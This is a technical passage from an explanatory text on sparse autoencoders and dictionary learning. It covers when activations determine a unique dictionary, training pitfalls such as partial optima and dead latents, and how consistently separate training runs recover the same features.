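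The choice of encoder depends partly on whether the researcher wants to know how an activation arose or what the network does with it. Suppose an earlier layer added the legal atom to the residual stream at strength 1. An accurate solver will recover that contribution even if French keeps a neuron that reads along the legal atom from detecting it. Existing comparisons do not settle whether the contribution affects the output. Mendoza-Smith kept the dictionary fixed and found that better codes preserved more of the model's predictions, but any reduction in reconstruction error could have this effect, whether or not the atoms match concepts. Vafaii and colleagues intervened on attributes, but with a different dictionary for each method. A decisive test would run such interventions with one dictionary and two sets of codes.

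## When does the data determine the dictionary?

The comparison of encoders assumed that the dictionary was known, and the worked examples assumed that d1, d2 and d3 were the true atoms. With a real network, a researcher has only the activations X. If X = DZ holds exactly for the true atoms and codes, it may also hold exactly for other pairs, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the constraints determine it except for the order and scale of its atoms.

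Uniqueness can fail in two ways. An activation may have several allowed codes even when D is known, and several dictionaries may fit the data even if each code is unique given D.

### Mixing the atoms and unmixing the codes

For any invertible matrix R with m rows and m columns,

DZ = (DR)(R⁻¹Z),

so the atoms DR and the codes R⁻¹Z fit the data exactly as well as D and Z. Take a dictionary with only the French atom d1 and the legal atom d2, and let R replace the legal atom by the sum d1 + d2 = (0.5, 0.866), which also has length 1. The text that is French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1 had the code (2, 1). Its new code is (1, 1), one part "French" and one part "French legal text", and the activation is the same. The two dictionaries differ on a purely legal text, whose code changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). The new code has a negative coefficient and an extra non-zero entry, so either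 non-negativity or a limit of k = 1 on such texts excludes this R. If the data contain no purely legal texts, neither constraint may help.

You can always reorder the atoms along with their coefficients, or double one atom and halve its coefficients, without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length of the atoms limits rescaling to a change of sign, and requiring non-negative codes rules that out too.

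Sparsity can exclude every R except those that reorder and rescale the atoms. Suppose there are three atoms, at most two are active, and every such code occurs. The allowed codes then form three planes that meet like two walls and the floor in the corner of a room. If R⁻¹ turns allowed codes into allowed codes, it must map each plane onto one of the three. Each axis is the line where two planes meet, so R⁻¹ also maps each axis onto an axis, which means R can only reorder and rescale. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, prove the same for any k smaller than m.

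Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on statistical independence between the coefficients instead of sparsity. Once each coefficient has variance 1, R can only be a rotation or reflection. If the coefficients are Gaussian, any rotation produces independent Gaussian coefficients again, so the data don't determine the axes. Comon showed in 1994 that the data determine the axes, up to order and sign, if at most one coefficient is Gaussian. But the usual linear version of ICA allows no more atoms than dimensions.

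When a dictionary is overcomplete, the codes can also change while the dictionary stays the same, as with the three atoms in the plane. R does not describe this freedom.

### When is a code unique?

The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different k-sparse codes, meaning codes with at most k non-zero entries. The difference between two such codes would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and D would map it to zero, so some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent. If the spark is 2k or less, some weighted sum of at most 2k atoms equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same activation.

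Any two of the three atoms in the plane are independent, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. Uniqueness fails at k = 2, since d1 + d2 = −d3 gives one activation the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). It holds again if codes must be non-negative. Two different codes for the same activation differ by the same amount in every entry, so if both are non-negative, the larger one has no zeros and uses all three atoms. Because the spark does not depend on the signs of the codes, the guarantee can be too pessimistic for autoencoders with non-negative codes.

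*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a version of this failure for encoders. For some dictionaries, every continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that meets the same error limit but activates different latents on some inputs. Two encoders can therefore share a dictionary and still produce different codes for the same input.

Any d + 1 atoms in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Randomly drawn atoms reach this maximum, which for d = 768 would allow k up to 384. However, atoms can be independent and still so close to dependent that a little noise makes two codes indistinguishable. Computing the spark is also NP-hard. Coherence gives a bound that is easy to compute. Take s atoms and write their inner products in a table, with 1 on the diagonal and values of at most μ, in absolute terms, everywhere else. If (s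 − 1)μ is below 1, the diagonal entry of each row outweighs all the others together, which makes the table invertible and the atoms independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the example μ is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 1.5 and the bound again covers only k = 1.

Overcomplete dictionaries can't have arbitrarily low coherence. The full table of inner products has m ones on its diagonal but a rank of at most d, which forces its squared entries to add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the other m(m − 1) entries gives the Welch bound:

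μ² ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

For three atoms in a plane this is 0.25, so μ is at least 0.5, as in the example. For 16,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, and the uniqueness guarantee reaches k = 14 at best. If the atoms are random, the largest overlap among that many pairs is typically about 0.21, which lowers the limit to k = 2. The one-pass autoencoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 was nearly this size and used about 36 latents per token. Nelson and colleagues, citing Zhu and colleagues, point out that trained dictionaries may also contain an atom and its near opposite. In that case μ is close to 1, and the guarantee covers k = 1 at most.

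The bound is this strict because it assumes that every active atom overlaps with every other as much as possible, and that the resulting interference always adds up. If 40 atoms are active with equal coefficients and each pair overlaps by 0.035, the interference on one atom can reach 39 × 0.035 = 1.37 times its own coefficient. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the interference is typically about √39 × 0.035 = 0.22 times the coefficient. Results about random dictionaries or typical combinations of atoms can therefore allow much larger k.

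One such result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. As Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, summarise it, a random dictionary allows recovery if

d ≥ C·k·log(m/k)

for some constant C. The permitted k now grows almost in proportion to d, instead of in proportion to √d. With m = 16,000 and k = 40, k·log(m/k) is about 240, so 768 dimensions are enough if C is no larger than 3.2. A trained dictionary is not random, though, and concepts such as "contract" and "court" probably occur together often and have overlapping atoms. These are the combinations for which an average over random ones says little.

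### Three rays or a whole plane

Now suppose the atoms are unknown. If every text contains a single concept, the activations lie on three rays from the origin along d1, d2 and d3. A dictionary with three atoms and k = 1 must have one atom along each ray, so the data determine it. Hillar and Sommer treat this as the simplest case of their theorem. In this case, m activations, one for each atom, are enough as long as no two atoms are parallel.

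With two concepts per text, the positive sums of each pair of d1, d2 and d3 fill the wedge between them, and the three wedges fill the plane. But any three directions that surround the origin divide the plane into three wedges in the same way, so every activation is a non-negative combination of at most two of them. One such choice is −d1, −d2 and −d3, which semi-NMF could not rule out either. With these atoms, x = (1.5, 0.866) has the code (0, 1, 2). The true code (2, 1, 0) has the same number of non-zero entries and the same sum, so this time neither a limit on k nor an L1 penalty selects it.

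If texts usually mix two concepts at equal strength, the false dictionary even looks better than the true one. The activation d1 + d2 equals −d3, so the false dictionary represents it with one atom instead of two. Each of these dictionaries gives every activation a unique non-negative code with at most two active atoms, so the only ambiguity is in which dictionary to choose.

The ambiguity arises because k equals d, so sparse combinations fill the whole space. If k is small enough compared with d, the activations lie on k-dimensional subspaces with empty space between them, and the atoms lie along the lines where these subspaces meet.

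### Theorems for exactly sparse data

Hillar and Sommer use this geometry to prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that the spark of D is greater than 2k, that X = DZ holds exactly with k-sparse codes, and that the data contain k + 1 randomly drawn codes for every possible set of k atoms. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of m atoms that also rebuilds X exactly with k-sparse codes equals D up to the order and scale of its atoms. The random coefficients lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem covers non-negative codes.

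A simpler version of the proof needs more data. A rival dictionary has a limited number of sets of k atoms, so if enough activations use the same k true atoms, at least k of those activations must share one set of k rival atoms. These activations span the same subspace as the k true atoms, so the k rival atoms span it too. If this holds for every set of k true atoms, the subspaces and their intersections are the same for both dictionaries, and the intersections determine the atoms.

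An earlier theorem by Aharon and colleagues required the rival dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too. Without that requirement, any training method that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes and m atoms has found D.

The amount of data required is less realistic. With 16,000 atoms and k = 2, there are 128 million possible pairs, so the theorem requires 384 million activations. With k = 14, it requires about 10⁴⁹. These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, and Hillar and Sommer see room for improvement.

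They also describe earlier work with colleagues in which they compressed 16-by-16-pixel photograph patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix and trained a dictionary on the result. The learned atoms looked like noise. But when they correlated the codes with the original patches, they found the same kind of small oriented patterns that a dictionary learns when trained directly on photographs. They compared only the general appearance of the patterns, not individual coefficients, but the result suggests that the codes can be recoverable even when the atoms look meaningless.

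Much less data is needed if we assume the codes are random. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) study an invertible dictionary, so m = d, with no noise. Each coefficient is non-zero independently with the same small probability, and the non-zero values follow a symmetric distribution without heavy tails. They prove that a constant multiple of d·log d activations is enough to determine the dictionary with high probability.

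Their proof uses the rows of Z, each of which holds one coefficient's values across all activations. Since D is invertible, every row of Z is a weighted sum of rows of X. If two coefficients are each non-zero in 10% of the activations, independently, their sum is non-zero in about 19%. Mixing rows therefore makes them denser, and the sparsest weighted sums of the rows of X are the true rows of Z. When each activation uses only a few atoms, recovery needs at least roughly d·log d activations, because with fewer, some atoms would probably never appear.

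Spielman and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds this solution with high probability. It needs more data, on the order of d²·log² d activations, and works when the average number of active atoms is at most on the order of √d, which is about 28 for d = 768. The row argument does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries, because the rows of Z are generally not weighted sums of the rows of X.

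In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) study when the true pair (D, Z) is a local minimum of the L1 norm among all pairs with DZ = X. This problem is closer to the training of early sparse autoencoders. They derive algebraic conditions for general dictionaries. They also consider a basis with sufficiently low coherence and codes from a Bernoulli–Gaussian model, in which each coefficient is zero or a Gaussian draw of either sign. In this case, the true pair is a local minimum with high probability, given a number of activations that again grows like m·log m.

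A case with two orthogonal atoms shows why the signs matter. If the French atom is tilted by a small angle φ towards the legal atom, a purely French text of strength a needs a small negative legal coefficient to correct the tilt, and its L1 norm rises by about aφ. A text with positive French and legal coefficients needs slightly less of the legal atom, so its norm falls by about aφ. If the legal coefficient is negative, the norm rises by the same amount. With random signs, the changes in the mixed texts cancel, so the tilt raises the total norm because of the purely French texts. With non-negative coefficients, the tilt lowers the norm of every mixed text, so the true dictionary is a local minimum only if French occurs at least as much alone as with legal language, weighted by strength.

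A local minimum guarantees only that no nearby dictionary is better. A better one may exist farther away, and gradient descent may not reach that minimum. *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) later gave a sufficient and almost necessary condition for local identifiability, and reported experiments suggesting a sharp boundary between success and failure.

### Non-negative factorisation and separability

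The non-negativity of NMF does not by itself determine the atoms. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly, but so do two atoms that point along the activations themselves, and many pairs in between. Because the codes must be non-negative, the data must lie inside the cone spanned by the atoms, but that cone can be wider than the data. If the data also include (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one cone is possible, because a wider one would need atoms with negative entries.

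Donoho and Stodden gave sufficient conditions for uniqueness in 2003. They considered pictures of an object with several parts, each in one of several positions, like the limbs of a stick figure. Separability means that every part in every position has a pixel that belongs to it alone. If separability holds and the pictures include every combination of positions, the factorisation is unique up to order and scale.

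Later work on NMF often uses "separability" to mean that each atom appears alone in at least one data point. If, in addition, no atom lies in the cone of the others, the atoms are the edges of the cone that the data span, and an algorithm can look for them there. The French, legal and numbers example is separable in this sense when every concept has a text to itself, but the method still fails because the atoms surround the origin, so their cone is the whole plane and has no edges. Separability therefore offers little help without a sparsity constraint when activations have entries of either sign and there are many atoms in all directions.

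### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

None of these theorems includes an encoder, which an autoencoder uses to compute its codes. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. In their model, each concept is absent with probability S, independently of the others, and has a positive strength when present. They prove that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error as S approaches 1, provided that no two true atoms have a positive inner product. If the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are concepts, this solution is unique up to the order of its atoms.

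At extreme sparsity, nearly every nonzero activation contains a single concept, and the ReLU then removes all the interference, as it did for the single-concept texts in the plane.

Both conditions are much stronger than they look. With 16,000 concepts and S = 0.999, an average activation contains 16 concepts, and only about two activations in a million contain fewer than two concepts. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive inner products with one another, so a layer with 768 dimensions could hold at most 1,536 such atoms. Researchers train dictionaries with far more atoms than that. An encoder bias could suppress small positive overlaps, but Cui and colleagues leave biases out.

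They also state, with no condition on S, that the true dictionary is still a minimiser if the atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The plane example contradicts this at low sparsity. If each concept is present with probability 0.6 and always at strength 1, texts with exactly two concepts make up 43% of the data and texts with one make up 29%. The true atoms rebuild the single-concept texts exactly and leave an error of 0.25 on each text with two. The false dictionary, made of the opposite atoms, rebuilds the two-concept texts exactly and leaves an error of 0.25 on each text with one. The average error is therefore 0.108 with the true dictionary and 0.072 with the false one.

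Finding the right atoms does not guarantee the right codes. Cui and colleagues give an example with three atoms at 120 degrees to each other. If we take the atoms to represent French, legal language and numbers, with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder returns the code (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this error comes from the one-pass encoder. But a solver that looks for sparse codes would not return the true code either, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs the same activation with two atoms instead of three.

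*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) groups this work with a result by Tang, Saini and colleagues in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They study an approximate loss that is valid for sufficiently sparse data and is minimised only by the true features. Both results, like the classical theorems, assume that the data arose in a particular way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* objects that such simple models poorly describe the data used to train real autoencoders, and instead derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have.

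Squires and Ravikumar offer the most general of these theorems. They describe a model by a distribution of codes and a rule that turns a code into an activation, possibly with noise. If two models produce the same distribution of activations, then under suitable conditions some one-to-one function converts the codes of one into those of the other. This function plays the role of R⁻¹ but need not be linear. The new codes must follow an allowed distribution, and the new rule must be an allowed rule. If only reorderings and rescalings meet both requirements, the model is identifiable.

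The "suitable conditions" are that different codes always produce different distributions of activations and that all allowed code distributions cover the same range of codes. The first condition permits Gaussian noise of a known shape. For sparse coding without noise, the theorem gives the familiar result that D is unique up to the order and scale of its atoms if the spark is greater than 2k and every combination of up to k atoms occurs. As stated, this version also requires coefficients of both signs, which the theorem of Hillar and Sommer does not. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the spark condition, so the result does not automatically apply to them.

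### Checking the assumptions on real activations

Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the spark of the decoder after training, which is useful because it does not require the true dictionary. If the learned dictionary passes and reconstructs the data exactly, then in their setting no other dictionary can do both. But this holds only for the chosen m and k. A researcher who allows more atoms, or more active atoms, may find another dictionary that fits.

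*How to check* each assumption differs a great deal:

| Assumption | Result that uses it | Check on a trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| X = DZ exactly, with k-sparse codes | Hillar and Sommer | The reconstruction error is easy to measure, and in practice it is not zero |
| Spark greater than 2k | Hillar and Sommer; Squires and Ravikumar | NP-hard to compute; coherence gives an easy but weak bound |
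| Every set of k atoms occurs | Hillar and Sommer; Squires and Ravikumar | Counting excludes it for large k: 16,000 atoms have about 10⁴⁸ sets of 14 |
| Atoms are active independently | Spielman and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | Correlations between latents are easy to compute, but the learned codes may differ from the true ones |
| No positive inner products | Cui and colleagues | Easy to compute; impossible if m is greater than 2d |

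One could try to infer the spark from the autoencoder's performance. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a spark greater than 2k, because encoding reverses decoding. If this reversal must work for every k-sparse code, however, the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues shows that no one-pass encoder can achieve it when the dictionary is overcomplete and k is at least 2.

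Nelson and colleagues replace the spark condition with one they can measure, an approximate version of the restricted isometry property. D has to roughly preserve the lengths of codes only for each set of atoms active in one or both of two observed activations. They prove that two autoencoders that satisfy this condition have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both also have a low reconstruction error and their active sets vary enough. For instance, no two atoms may always occur together. The coefficients within each active set must also vary in all directions. While translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, they found that the weaker form of this last assumption they had first published was insufficient.

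To measure the condition, they take the 2k latents with the largest encoder values for an activation. For each of these latents' atoms, they sum the squared inner products with the other selected atoms, then average the sums. Orthogonal atoms would score 0. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. The standard TopK autoencoders scored 0.183 on Pythia and 0.163 on DINOv2. Random atoms would score about 79/768 = 0.103, so atoms that the encoder selects together overlap moderately more than random ones would. Adding the score to the loss of an AbsTopK autoencoder lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia and from 0.159 to 0.130 on DINOv2.

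A low score does not prove that the condition holds, because the score is an average and the condition concerns the worst combination. If 78 of 80 atoms are orthogonal to all the rest and the other two have an inner product of 0.99 with each other, the score is only 0.025, even though those two atoms are almost interchangeable and their coefficients are nearly impossible to tell apart.

Nelson and colleagues trained a version with a five-step encoder on artificial data with 4,096 random atoms and k = 40, a setting far outside what the coherence bound covers. It reconstructed the data almost perfectly, and atoms matched across separate runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999. On Pythia, the squared error was between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations scaled to length 1. The theorem guarantees exact agreement only in the limit where that error goes to zero.

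## Does training find that dictionary, and do two runs agree?

A uniqueness theorem describes the best dictionary for a dataset, but training starts from random weights and follows the gradient of the loss, so it may stop at a worse dictionary or at a different one that is just as good. For a real network, the true dictionary is unknown, so researchers can't check the result against it. They can instead train twice and compare the two dictionaries.

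### Convex in each factor, but not in both

The smallest factorisation problem has one data point (the number 1), one atom d of any length and one coefficient z, with the loss (1 − dz)². For any fixed, non-zero z, the loss is a parabola in d with a single lowest point, and the same holds with d and z exchanged. A function that is convex in each factor when the other is fixed is called biconvex, and it need not be convex in both together. A convex function can't rise between two points of equal height, but this loss is 0 at (d, z) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 1 halfway between them, at (0, 0).

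The squared error ‖X − DZ‖² is biconvex too, and it remains biconvex with an L1 penalty or non-negative codes. Limiting each code to k non-zero entries makes the problem non-convex in Z, because the average of two k-sparse codes can have up to 2k non-zero entries.

Alternating algorithms can stop at a partial optimum, a pair of factors where changing either one alone brings no improvement. A partial optimum need not be a local minimum. In the one-number problem, (0, 0) is a partial optimum because the loss stays at 1 if only d or only z changes, but moving both to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98.

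In a sparse autoencoder the encoder weights take the place of Z, and the nonlinearity breaks the convexity. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the revised version of their paper from December 2025, prove that biconvexity survives piece by piece. They approximate the loss by counting only activations that contain a single concept:

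M1·‖t1 − D g(Wᵀt1)‖² + M2·‖t2 − D g(Wᵀt2)‖² + …

Here tj is the true atom of concept j, and Mj is the probability that concept j occurs alone, multiplied by its average squared strength. An activation pattern lists which concepts turn on which latents. As long as the pattern stays the same, every active latent outputs w·tj, which is linear in its encoder weights, and every inactive latent outputs zero. The loss is then convex in W for a fixed D, and in D for a fixed W. When a latent switches on or off for some concept, the formula changes and this convexity is no longer guaranteed.

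This argument also holds when the reconstruction target is not the input, so it covers transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP block from its input, and crosscoders, which encode activations from several layers together.

### One latent for two concepts

Tang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which count equally in the loss. The autoencoder has two latents, and only the one with the larger value may fire. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (0.5, 0.5), while latent 2's weights are all zero. Either concept alone gives latent 1 the value 1, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 for each concept, which makes the loss 1. The loss would be 0 if each concept had its own latent.

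Neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve this alone. The point (0.5, 0.5) is the mean of the two concepts, so any other output would increase the total error. With the output direction fixed, both errors are at right angles to it, so changing the strength of the activation doesn't help either.

This is a partial optimum, but training need not get stuck there. Suppose latent 1 reads and writes along the same unit vector u = (cos θ, sin θ), so that the autoencoder multiplies its input by the rank-one matrix uuᵀ. The error is sin²θ for the first concept and cos²θ for the second, so the total is 1 at every angle. The example is the case where θ is 45 degrees. At 0 degrees, latent 1 reconstructs the first concept perfectly and ignores the second, so a small positive weight on the second concept is enough to make latent 2 fire and lower the loss. The weights can therefore move from the bad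 solution to the perfect one without the loss ever rising. The gradient is zero along the flat part of this path, but random variation between training batches can still move the weights.

The rule that only one latent may fire also matters. With a plain ReLU, setting latent 2's encoder and decoder vectors to 0.1·(1, −1) would lower the loss from 1 to 0.98, so the configuration would not even be a local minimum. Under the one-latent rule, latent 2 does not fire on the first concept because its value there, 0.1, is lower than latent 1's.

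The example also needs the two concepts to count equally. If the first counts twice as much, the best output for the encoder weights (1, 1) is (0.67, 0.33), and the best encoder weights for that output are (1.2, 0.6). Each further round doubles the ratio of the first weight to the second, until latent 1 represents only the first concept. This contradicts a theorem by Tang and colleagues that a partial optimum exists for every achievable pattern that divides the concepts among the latents and gives several to one latent. Their proof shows only that the gradient has no component along the latent's current encoder weights, not that the whole gradient is zero. Bad solutions may still be common, as Safran and Shamir found earlier for small two-layer ReLU networks, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

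### Dead latents

Latent 2 in the example is dead. Because it never fires, its weights don't affect the reconstruction, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. A dead latent can revive only if something else changes, for instance if the values of competing latents fall. Until then, it wastes capacity and its weights stay near their random starting values, which differ from run to run.

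One remedy for dead latents is the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that counts a latent as dead after more than 20 batches in a row without firing. It then selects the dead latents with the largest encoder values and trains them to rebuild the residual, which gives them a gradient again.

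Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, gives dead latents new weights that point towards badly reconstructed activations. In the example, pointing latent 2 at (1, 0) makes it the most active latent on the first concept and immediately halves the loss. Latent 1 can then move to the second concept.

Tang and colleagues tested resampling on an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Over 30,000 training steps, resampling after step 5,000 led to a lower final loss than standard training. They interpret this as an escape from partial optima, but the loss would also be lower if the autoencoder just had more working latents. The result is therefore better evidence for resampling than for the theory.

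### A benchmark with known atoms

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench to measure how often training recovers the true atoms. It consists of 100,000 artificial 768-dimensional activations, made from 1,000 true atoms whose pairwise inner products are at most 0.1. Each atom is present in an activation with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The autoencoders have 16,000 latents, and a true atom counts as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

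They also propose feature anchoring, which fixes some features approximately in advance. The loss gains a penalty on the squared distance between known directions and the weights of a few chosen latents. In the benchmark, 100 of the true atoms serve as anchors, and the score covers only the others:

| Method | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best similarity, no anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
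| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka (loss summed over several sparsity levels) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.940 |

The ReLU autoencoder did hardly better than chance by this measure, since the best of 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach about 0.15. However, scoring the encoder can give a good dictionary a low score. In the French and legal example, the untied encoder that returned the exact code read French along (1, 0.577) and legal language along (0, 1.155). Each direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with its atom, so that autoencoder would score 0% for these two concepts at a threshold of 0.95, even though its decoder contains the true atoms.

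The gains from anchoring are modest, and they depend on the number of active latents. An average activation contains 10 concepts. With k = 32, the TopK autoencoder recovered every true atom without anchoring, while with k = 128 it recovered 86.7% without anchoring and 88.0% with it. Setting k closer to the truth therefore helped far more than knowing a tenth of the atoms. (For anchored ReLU autoencoders, another comparison in the paper gives 85.5% recovery in the same setting, next to an average best similarity of 0.292. Both figures can't be right, because 85.5% of the similarities above 0.95 would give an average of at least 0.81.)

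The benchmark is also a poor test of the theory behind it. Like the analysis by Cui and colleagues, the theory omits biases. Its approximation of the loss requires each concept to be present with a probability of at most 1/n, where n is the number of concepts. That limit is 0.001 here, but the benchmark uses 0.01. Only about one activation in 2,300 contains exactly one concept, so the approximate loss ignores nearly all the data. The bound on its error is 100 times the largest squared error of any reconstruction, so it is uninformative. TopK also recovered more of the atoms when the probability was further above 0.001, with 82.2% recovered at 0.005 and 98.8% at 0.1.

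Anchoring looked more effective on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. Tang and colleagues used the average embeddings of 30 ImageNet classes as anchors, and recovery rose from 0% to 24% for the TopK autoencoder. But CLIP's true atoms are unknown, so they measured recovery by comparing the latents with class averages, which are the same kind of direction as the anchors.

### The same data with different seeds

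Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for autoencoders as agreement between independent trainings on unlimited data. Researchers can measure agreement on finite data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of the language model Pythia-160M. The two were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

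Latents have no fixed order, so comparing the runs requires pairing their latents first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine runs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

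A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it is a lenient standard for calling two atoms the same. An atom halfway between two orthogonal concepts has a similarity of 0.707 with both and would count as a match for either. The similarities in this experiment mostly fell into a high group and a low group, so the exact threshold matters less.

Two runs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when the autoencoder had more latents or a larger k, and a larger fraction when training lasted longer. ReLU and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK autoencoders did. Latents that fired often were more likely to be shared, though some unshared ones also fired often.

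Many of the unshared latents seemed meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires, on a scale from 0 to 1. One latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The latent it was matched with in the other run responded to letters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

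### Higher agreement, and different measures of it

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, because explaining thousands of latents is wasted work if the next run produces different ones. It measures agreement by matching the atoms from two runs one-to-one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

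This is consistent with the 42%, because an average similarity and a share above a threshold are different quantities. Song and colleagues also compared only decoders, used half as many latents and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average best similarity, the share of latents above 0.7, and a stricter share that requires both encoder and decoder to agree.

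Similarity also varied widely with how often a latent fired. It averaged 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Song and colleagues also asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how alike the explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.12 averaged 1.7. Similar atoms thus tend to respond to similar text, which geometric similarity alone doesn't guarantee.

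Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 96 seeds so that they could estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

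| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK even at almost the same explained variance (0.856 against 0.862), though the ReLU autoencoders needed almost three times as many active latents. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable. Their ReLU autoencoders had many latents that almost never fired, which lowers the average stability across all latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents. This difference may explain the conflict, but neither paper tests it.

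The unstable latents mattered less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. Removing stable latents damaged the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although unstable latents fire a little under half as often as stable ones. The explanations of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation more often.

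A control experiment used autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatic explanations could still score well. So agreement between runs reflected something about the trained network that the explanation scores did not.

### Keeping the atoms close to the data

One way to raise agreement is to restrict where the atoms can lie. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues require every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, as in archetypal analysis. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. The dictionary is then

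D = CA + Λ.

The columns of C are the centres, which stay fixed. Each column of A holds the weights for one atom, and these weights are learned during training. In the strict version, Λ is zero. The relaxed version allows a small learned deviation Λ, because the centres don't include the most extreme activations. The encoder can come from any ordinary sparse autoencoder, and here it is TopK.

The tests on the vision model DINOv2 used 2,000 atoms and four runs per method. Stability is the average cosine similarity of the atoms after the best matching:

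| Method | Stability | Explained variance | Largest overlap between atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.838 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 |

(Convex NMF also builds its atoms from data points. The comparison leaves out ordinary NMF, because the activations contain negative numbers, and k-means, which appears only in a separate accuracy test.)

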